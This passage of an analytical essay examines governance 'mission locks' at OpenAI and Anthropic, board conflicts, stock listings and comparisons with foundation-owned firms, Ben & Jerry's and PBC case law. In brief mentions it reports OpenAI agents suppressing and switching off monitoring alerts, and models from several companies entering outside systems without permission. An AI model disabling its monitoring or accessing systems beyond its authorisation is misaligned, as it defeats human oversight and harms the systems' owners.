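The memorandum gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on its own board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who warns of irreversible loss of control and once led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. He is a much more serious choice than the rule required. In *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment published a year after the restructuring, critics concede that his appointment met the condition but say it looked like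 a public relations move during the uproar over the breach.

Whatever the motive for his appointment, Christiano gives the Foundation a first-rate technical critic and a second director who has no duty to the company's shareholders. He and Kolter can ask questions, record their dissent and resign in public, but they cannot outvote the other nine directors. Those nine owe a duty to the mission in one meeting and have to weigh shareholders' interests in the next, sometimes on the same subject. To address this conflict, the memorandum requires them to attend annual training from the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

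*OpenAI Report Card* also lists business ties between OpenAI and its leaders. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Altman has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. In all, he holds more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI firm that partners with OpenAI. The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes make it harder to treat the board as disinterested, though they do not by themselves show that OpenAI paid too much or that conflicted directors took part in the decisions.

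The Foundation has its own financial interest. Its shares were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so any delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would cost it about $2 billion on paper. It also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed over caution. The warrant's effect is probably small. The stake's value at the restructuring implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, and by late 2026 investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Ignoring new shares, the price needs to quadruple by 2040, or grow by about 10 per cent a year. Holding back one model for six months would make little difference to whether it does.

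### What critics and the attorneys general have done since

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026. It judged that OpenAI had kept five and presumably another eight. It rated three as possibly broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the promise of resources for the Foundation, and the promise that most of the company's directors would be independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, and Christiano's appointment has since settled one of them. Much of this is guesswork because the contracts and the meetings with the attorneys general are private.

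*OpenAI Report Card* gives the harsher verdict that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also alleges that OpenAI dropped "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring and has dissolved four safety teams over about two years. But the memorandum leaves unchanged the legally binding version of the mission, which is in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. Dissolving a team also doesn't prove that its work has stopped, since a company can reassign its members.

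OpenAI's first annual report on its mission should have settled some of these arguments. It was due by late October 2026, counting from the restructuring. OpenAI had not published it by September, and it is unclear whether it has since. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the committee has used its powers, what OpenAI told the committee about the incidents, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. The memorandum requires only that the report "demonstrate" progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply by describing charitable grants and popular products.

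California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, widening the inquiry to other incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to explaining the steps it had taken (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

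Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He blames the breach on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He claims that OpenAI's testing violated California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, a legal term for a danger or obstruction that affects the community. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits it earned through them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

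In its defence, OpenAI points to its published technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. Bonta had already cited the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

As reported, these claims rest on laws that apply to any business, not on Bonta's authority over charities or on the 2025 memorandum. A judge could therefore order OpenAI to test its models more safely without deciding whether the Foundation's directors did their job. The evidence may still matter for that question, because if Bonta proves that OpenAI put growth before safety, it will be difficult to argue that the company's directors considered only the mission.

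### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026 and now expects to list in 2027. Brockman, its president, told staff in a memo that revenue would be the company's most important business measure. He wanted them to accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but "resist those which get in the way of the mission", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Revenue had been flat since the end of September and was about 20 per cent below its internal goal. Pressure to release new products is therefore likely to be strong whether or not OpenAI lists.

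A stock market listing would make the financial cost of caution public. If the committee halted a major model and the shares fell by 5 per cent in a day, the Foundation's $200 billion stake would lose $10 billion on paper, ten times what the Foundation planned to spend on grants in the year from March 2026. Employees' shares would also lose value. In 2023, when employees had only an occasional chance to sell their shares, they forced the board to reverse itself within days.

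New shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake. If it fell from 26 per cent to 15 per cent, the share of other shareholders' votes needed to remove a director would drop from about 90 per cent to 78 per cent. The rule that shareholders can remove only one-third of the board a year would still slow any attempt to replace it, provided that OpenAI keeps the rule after listing.

Going public would help oversight in some ways. A company selling shares to the public has to disclose the main risks to its business and who controls it, including major conflicts of interest. OpenAI's prospectus should therefore reveal far more about the Foundation's rights, and perhaps about the committee's contract, than outsiders know now. Investors who bought shares after reading it would have less reason to complain if the committee later stopped a profitable release.

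Nearly all the Foundation's control lasts only as long as it holds its Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up, and nine of its 11 directors also serve the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing. If the directors chose to give up control, the attorneys general would probably have 21 days' notice in which to go to court.

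## Can Anthropic's trust hold a listed company to its mission?

Anthropic reached the stock market before OpenAI, and it uses a different structure to protect its mission. Its seven co-founders all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, with no nonprofit in charge, and gave much of the power to choose its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who own no shares in the company.

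Anthropic says it created the trust because a PBC's directors answer only to shareholders, so they have little reason to favour the public when it costs shareholders money. The trust is a different kind of shareholder, with votes but almost no interest in profit. Anthropic expects the trustees to leave ordinary business decisions alone and focus on rare, extreme ones, such as whether the company checks a future model for catastrophic risks or rushes it to market.

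### What the trustees can do

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal. Its goal matches Anthropic's, so the trustees must see that the company balances its interests as a public benefit corporation is meant to. They have no instruction to put safety first, whereas OpenAI's directors, at least on paper, must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions.

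Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but Morley and colleagues explain that they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, receive no shares and often attend board meetings.

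The trustees' right to advance notice covers actions that could significantly change the company or its business, and it is unclear whether launching a dangerous model counts. They can also ask for any information or resources that reasonably suit their purpose, but the company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger right, because its own board decides which requests are reasonable.

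Since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to enforce the trustees' duties in court. The trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but not to the people the mission is supposed to protect.

### Five classes of share

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. Anthropic has four other classes, which separate votes from money in different ways.

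| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders control (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes Class T directors, but generally has no other vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only, mostly in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity | None |
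| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal, so removing their votes greatly affects who can pressure Anthropic.

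The founders' 50.1 per cent stays fixed however many Class A shares the company issues. Their financial stake is much smaller. The holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 13 per cent of the company at its listing, which is slightly too high because it includes some stock options. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore decide the result. Together, those four would own about 7 per cent of the company.

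### Who fills the seven board seats

Press accounts differ on how many directors the trust elects. The Tech Portal reports four of the seven, as does Reuters in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a story on the draft prospectus carried by The Straits Times. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Boston 25 News, reports that the trust directly elects only three and that one more seat has special rules.

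The Class A and Class F shareholders elect three directors, so in practice the founders choose them. Two are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board. The draft prospectus did not name the third.

The trust fills three seats on its own. Its known choices are Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, is also on the board, but when Anthropic announced his appointment, it did not say who chose him.

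The trust nominates the seventh director. But nobody can take or lose that seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the Associated Press expects the founders to control. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, according to KSL.

The prospectus supports the Associated Press's account. It says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, calls one of these seats "trickier" than the others. The two accounts are consistent if there are four Class T seats and the trust fully controls only three.

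This is weaker than the original plan, under which the trust would have chosen three of five directors without anyone's consent. The founders now control three seats and can block a candidate for the deciding seventh seat. But once they accept a director for that seat, they apparently cannot remove that person without the trust's agreement, so the director could become quite independent of both sides.

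Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, normally requires a company's nominating committee to be independent, which would keep the company's president off it. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from this rule, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board. The exemption allows Anthropic's president, who is also a founder, to sit on the committee and help limit the trust's power in practice.

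### If the trust wants a launch delayed

Suppose the trustees learn that a new model might help criminals attack power grids. They want three more months of testing, and Dario Amodei refuses.

The trustees cannot order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove any employee, even once it had chosen most of the board. The trustees can ask for the test results and put their case to the directors. The board can instruct the chief executive to wait, or replace him, if four of its seven members agree.

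If the trust's three directors support a delay and the founders' three oppose it, the seventh director decides. The trust can replace one of its own three who sides with management, but it cannot replace the seventh without the committee's consent. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is tied and the proposal to delay fails. Management normally decides when to launch a product, so it can go ahead unless four directors vote for a delay.

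Replacing a director also takes time, and the new one would not have to follow the trustees' orders. Directors owe their duties to the company and must balance the interests that PBC law lists. A director the trust appointed to delay the launch could read the test results and honestly conclude that it should go ahead.

The trustees would be in a stronger position if they acted months earlier, by choosing directors who care about dangerous models and know enough to question management. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed its prospectus. It is unclear whether this committee can stop a launch on its own, as the OpenAI Foundation's committee can. Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, most of whom also run the company they oversee, but the Foundation has a more direct power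 to stop a model.

Anthropic designed the trust this way partly to avoid instability. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic consulted about the trust, thought it was possible. Directors chosen by the trust could still dismiss a chief executive, though they would now need the seventh director's support. Staff could then leave and customers could switch to another model, which is the problem that defeated OpenAI's board.

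### If shareholders want the trust abolished

Suppose the board delays the launch, the share price falls, and angry investors want to abolish the trust. They would lose an ordinary vote unless the founders joined them, because the Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes.

The rules for changing the trust's powers are stricter. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees and shareholders can change those powers by agreement. The trustees and the board could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" in case the experiment goes wrong, and says the required majority grows as the trust's power does.

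When it announced the trust, Anthropic did not say how large the majority had to be. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that uses AI to check its entries, puts it at 75 per cent of the voting power from September 2023 to November 2025. That rule left out some shares, and there was another route based on majorities of the founders' and investors' shares. Some reports give 85 per cent for the period since then. This would fit Anthropic's statement that the threshold rises, but the figure remains unconfirmed for the listed company, which has a new set of share classes.

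If the threshold is 85 per cent and the Class F share counts in full, outside investors could not abolish the trust even if they all voted together, because they have at most 49.9 per cent. The founders could not do it alone either, because they would need another 34.9 points, about 70 per cent of everyone else's votes.

Employees may have more influence than this calculation suggests, because their Class E shares carry votes on certain special matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders protect the trust from Wall Street but are also best placed to overrule it.

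That will change if the founders leave. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct. When no more than two founders or their successors remain, the Class F share begins to expire, and the Class E shares expire with it. The trust would still choose most of the board, and ordinary shareholders would hold the other votes. If the threshold were still 85 per cent, investors with just over 15 per cent of the votes could block the trust's abolition.

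The directors would also serve staggered three-year terms in three groups. Shareholders usually dislike this arrangement because they can't replace the whole board at once, but here it would slow down an investor who wanted to abandon the mission. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

### What the trust has done

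Anthropic wrote a version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021. The trust was established in 2023 with the right to elect one of five directors. Its early choices included Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Hastings, who joined the board in May 2025. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, praised Hastings's leadership, philanthropy and interest in AI's effects on society, according to Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025).

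Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board by 2027. On 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Narasimhan, the company announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority. But the trust had clearly appointed only three of the board's seven members at that point. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston tried to work out who the fourth was. He first suspected Liddell but later thought Anthropic was more likely to be counting Daniela Amodei, the company's president, in which case the trust's majority depended on an insider.

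The trust's majority on the board lasted less than six weeks. Kreps left on 22 May, which reduced the trust's directors to three out of six. The trust's power to elect a majority is of little use while one of its seats is vacant, at least in a dispute that divides the board.

The trust has also had vacancies. Its first members included Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. By August 2026 only three of the usual five trustees remained: Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left that month to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Overseers who may later work for a company have a reason to stay on good terms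 with it, though there is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic while he was a trustee.

Kingston thinks the remaining trustees represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the danger of losing control of AI. Bernanke, however, endorsed a book warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. The directors the trust has chosen come mainly from the leadership of large companies. They may be good at running a board, and Narasimhan has brought medicines through strict regulation, but questioning the results of an unfamiliar safety test takes a different skill.

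It is unclear whether the trust has changed any important decision. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Straits Times' account of the prospectus describes this as one of the company's own safety measures, and little public evidence shows what part, if any, the trustees played. They may have pushed for the restriction or only heard about it at a board meeting. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified under oath that his committee delayed models, but nobody has given comparable public evidence about Anthropic's trust.

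### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, criticized Anthropic for publishing neither the trust agreement nor the size of the majority shareholders needed to overrule the trustees. If that majority was easy to reach, investors would never have to use it, because the trustees would avoid decisions that might provoke them. The critique argued that Anthropic was probably keeping the details secret because they would look bad, and suggested letting an independent auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion. It accepted that somebody might need a way to intervene if the trust collapsed or abused its position.

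A particular concern in the critique was that Amazon and Google might control enough shares to get rid of the trust. The prospectus largely resolves this, since their Class N shares carry no general vote. But the founders are in the position that the critique warned investors might hold. They manage the company, choose three directors, have a say over the seventh and control 50.1 per cent of general votes. If they came to believe that Anthropic had to release a risky model to keep up with its rivals, they would also be the people with the most power to stop the release.

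Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with management would have to go through the effort of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says public benefit is harder to measure than profit, especially for a company whose leaders expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone richer. A director could sincerely defend an early launch because it would help medical researchers, or a delay because the model might help terrorists. Kreps also thinks people in Silicon Valley may be so sure they are doing good that they fail to ask the right questions.

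Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That seems a fair reading of the trust's recent appointments. The trustees choose their own successors, so they could correct this flaw by appointing specialists in AI safety at any time.

### What the structure protects

The case for Anthropic's structure is stronger if the main threat comes from investors. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Musk offered far more than the company's advisers thought it was worth, so its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they believed he would run it badly. Directors of a PBC can consider other interests. A bidder for Anthropic would also need the founders' votes, and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder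 LLC* says the company told investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger more difficult.

Investors bought the shares knowing this. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". According to NDTV Profit, the company also says it could delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of its public benefit purpose. Anthropic also told investors that it chose not to build image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety.

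However, the warnings allow Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit but do not require it to. Not building an image generator is also a fairly easy sacrifice for a company whose main business is text and code. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety.

The founders have promised to give 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares to charity, so they have less personal reason to chase a higher share price. At the listing price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. If a delayed launch cut the price by 5 per cent, each would lose about $1 billion on paper, including about $200 million they planned to keep. That is a small loss for someone who would still have about $4 billion. But a founder may care just as much about beating OpenAI, and charities also receive more when the price is high.

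### What the listing changed

Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft prospectus confidentially on 1 June, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The most important change to its governance was the founders' new voting power. Weinberg and Pau reported in August that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes, which its leaders had never had, because years of fundraising had reduced the founders' stakes. Dario Amodei owned about 2 per cent.

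Under the 2023 design, Anthropic's later investors elected their own director. The new board reportedly has no separate seat for investors, and the founders can decide all three elections in which ordinary shareholders vote. These changes reduce investors' power over the company, but they also make it harder for the trust to act without the founders.

Anthropic's share price can now fall if investors dislike its caution, as OpenAI's could after a listing. A 5 per cent fall would cost investors, including employees, about $55 billion. Most existing shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days, or until about May 2027, although staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings immediately. The founders have to wait for up to a year. In a dispute during the first few months, most employees would therefore hold shares that could lose value before they could sell them. At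 OpenAI in 2023, employees with a share sale at stake helped to force the board to back down.

Some of the new shareholders also have a business interest in fast growth. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other technology companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Several sell the chips or cloud services that Anthropic has committed to buying. They cannot outvote the founders, but Anthropic may still listen to suppliers it depends on.

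Gadinis thinks the extra openness of a listing could restrain Anthropic as much as its formal structure does, because investors will keep asking questions and the company will want their trust. American law requires a listed company to report within four business days when a director resigns or a new one joins, so outsiders will be able to see when one of the trust's seats becomes vacant and how long it stays empty. In May 2026, when the trust's directors lost their majority, Kreps announced his departure on LinkedIn.

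## How have mission locks fared elsewhere, and what governs AI companies without one?

OpenAI's nonprofit has had its present powers only since 2025, and Anthropic's trust dates from 2023, so neither has much of a record. Founders in northern Europe have been handing their companies to foundations for more than a century, and economists have compared those companies with ordinary ones.

### Companies that belong to foundations

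An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a business and has no owners of its own. The founder gives it the shares permanently, its board usually chooses its own successors, and it generally cannot dissolve while its purpose still applies. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk in Denmark, as well as Bosch in Germany. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 in Denmark, of which about 400 are economically significant.

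*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 other firms a year from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned firms averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers also made separate comparisons with larger firms and with family firms. The table shows how foundation-owned firms differed after adjustments for size, industry and profit.

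| Compared with | Owners' money as a share of assets | Odds of closing or merging in a year | Managers leaving after a profitable year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other firms | 11 points higher | 36% lower | 7 fewer per 100 firms |
| Larger firms | 8 points higher | 58% lower | 8 fewer per 100 firms |
| Family firms | 6 points higher | No clear difference | 3 fewer per 100 firms |

A company funded more by its owners' money and less by loans can absorb bigger losses. But the foundations still held managers accountable. After a loss-making year, their firms had about 7 more manager departures per 100 firms than family firms did, perhaps because family owners find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives.

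A foundation-owned firm had a 30 per cent chance of lasting more than 40 years, against 10 per cent for other firms. But founders usually donate a company that already exists, and Thomsen and colleagues accept that this explains part of the gap. If firms closed at a steady rate that left 10 per cent alive after 40 years, about 32 per cent of those that had already reached the age of 20 would reach 40. If founders donated their firms at that age, this could account for the whole gap, even if the foundations did nothing to help firms survive.

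Foundation ownership doesn't seem to hurt profits. Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) found that foundation-owned firms did slightly better than others among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992. Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2025) studied 296 listed companies in many countries from 2001 to 2020, including 97 that foundations controlled. After adjustments, the foundation-controlled companies' annual return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Their credit risk also seems to be lower, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024), which draws on a sample of 411 listed companies.

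It is hard to tell whether foundations cause any of this, because founders rarely donate a failing company. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder can predict profits that far ahead. This is a good answer to the concern that founders donate the companies they expect to do well, but a lasting trait, such as a careful company culture, could lead to both a donation and steady profits. They conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive. Several industrial foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research.

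Some of the findings are less encouraging for AI companies. Foundation-owned companies that stayed off the stock market had a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points higher than similar listed ones, and they invested more. Schröder and Thomsen suspect that pressure from outside shareholders weakens the foundation's long-term commitment. Thomsen and colleagues also note that foundations rely on the company's own profits and dislike diluting their stake, which can limit access to capital. That could be a problem for frontier AI companies, which need far more money than they earn.

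Most industrial foundations also have a different purpose: they exist to keep a company going, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's locks are supposed to protect outsiders, if necessary at the company's expense. A company's survival and profits therefore don't show whether its foundation would stop a lucrative but dangerous product. The closest evidence is in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, which reports that foundation-owned firms in 28 countries scored 7.7 to 8.3 points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. Those ratings are weak evidence of how a board would handle a rare catastrophic risk.

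### Ben & Jerry's

Founders who sell their company can try to protect its mission by contract. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield did this when they sold their ice cream company to the consumer goods group Unilever in 2000 for a reported $326 million. Unilever agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep an independent board to lead its social mission and protect its "brand integrity", according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*.

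The arrangement lasted for two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling its products in areas disputed by Israelis and Palestinians, and Unilever responded by selling the brand and distribution rights there to the Israeli licensee. Ben & Jerry's sued in a federal court in New York in July 2022 to block the sale, and the two sides settled in December. In 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, accusing it of restricting the brand's activism, dismantling its board and cutting off money for its charity.

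In December 2025, while the second case was under way, Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9 per cent stake. By 1 January 2026 Magnum had removed the independent directors from the Ben & Jerry's board, leaving one Unilever appointee and the chief executive. Magnum says the removed directors had become ineligible, some because they had exceeded their term limits and others because of alleged misconduct. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Ben & Jerry's charity joined the lawsuit in March after Magnum stopped funding it. Magnum said it remained committed to funding the charity.

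On 21 August 2026 the judge dismissed most of the case against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). RetailDetail's *Rechter verwerpt meeste klachten Ben & Jerry's tegen Unilever* reports that the judge threw out seven of ten claims and narrowed an eighth. The two that survived in full concern overdue payments to Ben & Jerry's and to Palestinian almond farmers. The case against Magnum continues, so whether Magnum could lawfully remove the directors apparently remains undecided. Cohen wants to buy the company back, but Magnum refuses to sell. He told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the dispute was about whether the brand would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

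The board's contractual powers seem to have worked mainly while its stands cost the owner little. Once they became expensive, the owner controlled the money and the board could only sue, and its second lawsuit was still unresolved when the directors lost their seats. Delay would matter even more in AI, because a company can release a model in a day. A committee with a contractual right to stop a release would need a judge willing to issue an emergency order, or a public official ready to go to court on its behalf.

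### Has anyone enforced a public benefit in court?

Investors will buy shares in public benefit corporations, as they have in the drug-industry software maker Veeva, the insurer Lemonade and the glasses retailer Warby Parker. But none of the three has an outside trust or foundation that chooses its directors, so whether it keeps to its purpose depends on whoever holds the votes. None is known for a public fight over giving up profit for its mission.

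Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but there was no direct case law on it until July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The first case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies. MPower ran short of cash in early 2025, and its board approved a financing deal that gave two of its largest lenders control. Investors sued, saying the committee responsible for the deal had breached its duties.

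When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must try to get shareholders the best price, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. The judge held that this rule does not apply to a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) explains. According to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*, the judge suggested that courts might examine such sales under a special standard, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", but dismissed every claim without defining it. Delaware law protects PBC directors who make an informed, rational decision in which they have no personal stake, and Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that the investors had not overcome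 that protection.

The ruling would help Anthropic's directors refuse a rich but reckless bidder. It would also help directors who released a risky model after reading the test results, because the protection doesn't depend on which interests they favor. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concludes that such boards should have "significant protection and flexibility".

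A stock market listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Under the statute in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), shareholders must together hold 2 per cent of the shares to enforce the balancing duty or, in a listed company, $2 million of shares if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, whereas 2 per cent of the company would have cost more than $20 billion. A pension fund or a few wealthy critics could now bring a case.

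Shareholders would struggle to make the directors pay damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for mistakes made in good faith. Under Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024), a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance the required interests properly has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for this purpose, unless the company's charter says otherwise. A court could still order the company to act, but nobody appears to have won a case forcing a PBC to pursue its public benefit. Glover and Korn (2026) say the statute had produced almost no case law on sales of control before the MPower ruling, and the investors in that case were not trying to enforce a mission.

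### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014 and covered its large losses. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes another proposal, for a legal structure like a nonprofit's. The founders reportedly wanted this structure because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI.

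Google ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI group. *Should we break up Google DeepMind?* argues that the merger further compromised the lab's independence. Cohen and Greenfield had at least secured their promise before they sold their company, whereas DeepMind's founders were asking an owner that already had the shares and was covering the losses.

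### Founder control at Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta is an ordinary corporation, so its directors have no stated public benefit to balance against shareholders' interests. Mark Zuckerberg holds a class of shares that carry ten votes each, which gives him about 60 per cent of the votes with roughly 14 per cent of the shares. He can therefore choose the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required an outsider to assess each year whether the company was having a positive effect on society and the environment, and required xAI to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* says xAI never delivered these reports. xAI gave up the status in 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning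 its charitable purpose, but one of his lawyers was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in May 2025.

A month after xAI dropped its benefit corporation status, it began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis. The pollution controls it had promised were still missing when MediaPost published its article. The timing suggests a connection, but xAI had ignored its reporting duty while it was a benefit corporation, so it might well have installed the turbines anyway.

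SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in a share swap in February 2026, as it-daily's *Following the merger* reports. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June and renamed the AI business SpaceXAI in July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). A listed company that also launches rockets and runs a social network now makes the decisions about the chatbot Grok. Its investors own shares in the whole company and cannot vote on the AI business alone.

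### Does legal form predict conduct?

In 2026, companies with a mission lock did not consistently behave differently from those without one. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but Meta, which has no mission lock, also delayed Muse for several months. Models from all three companies also got into outside systems without permission. The heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown and Zuckerberg rejected it, though supporting a slowdown is a much smaller commitment than delaying a product.

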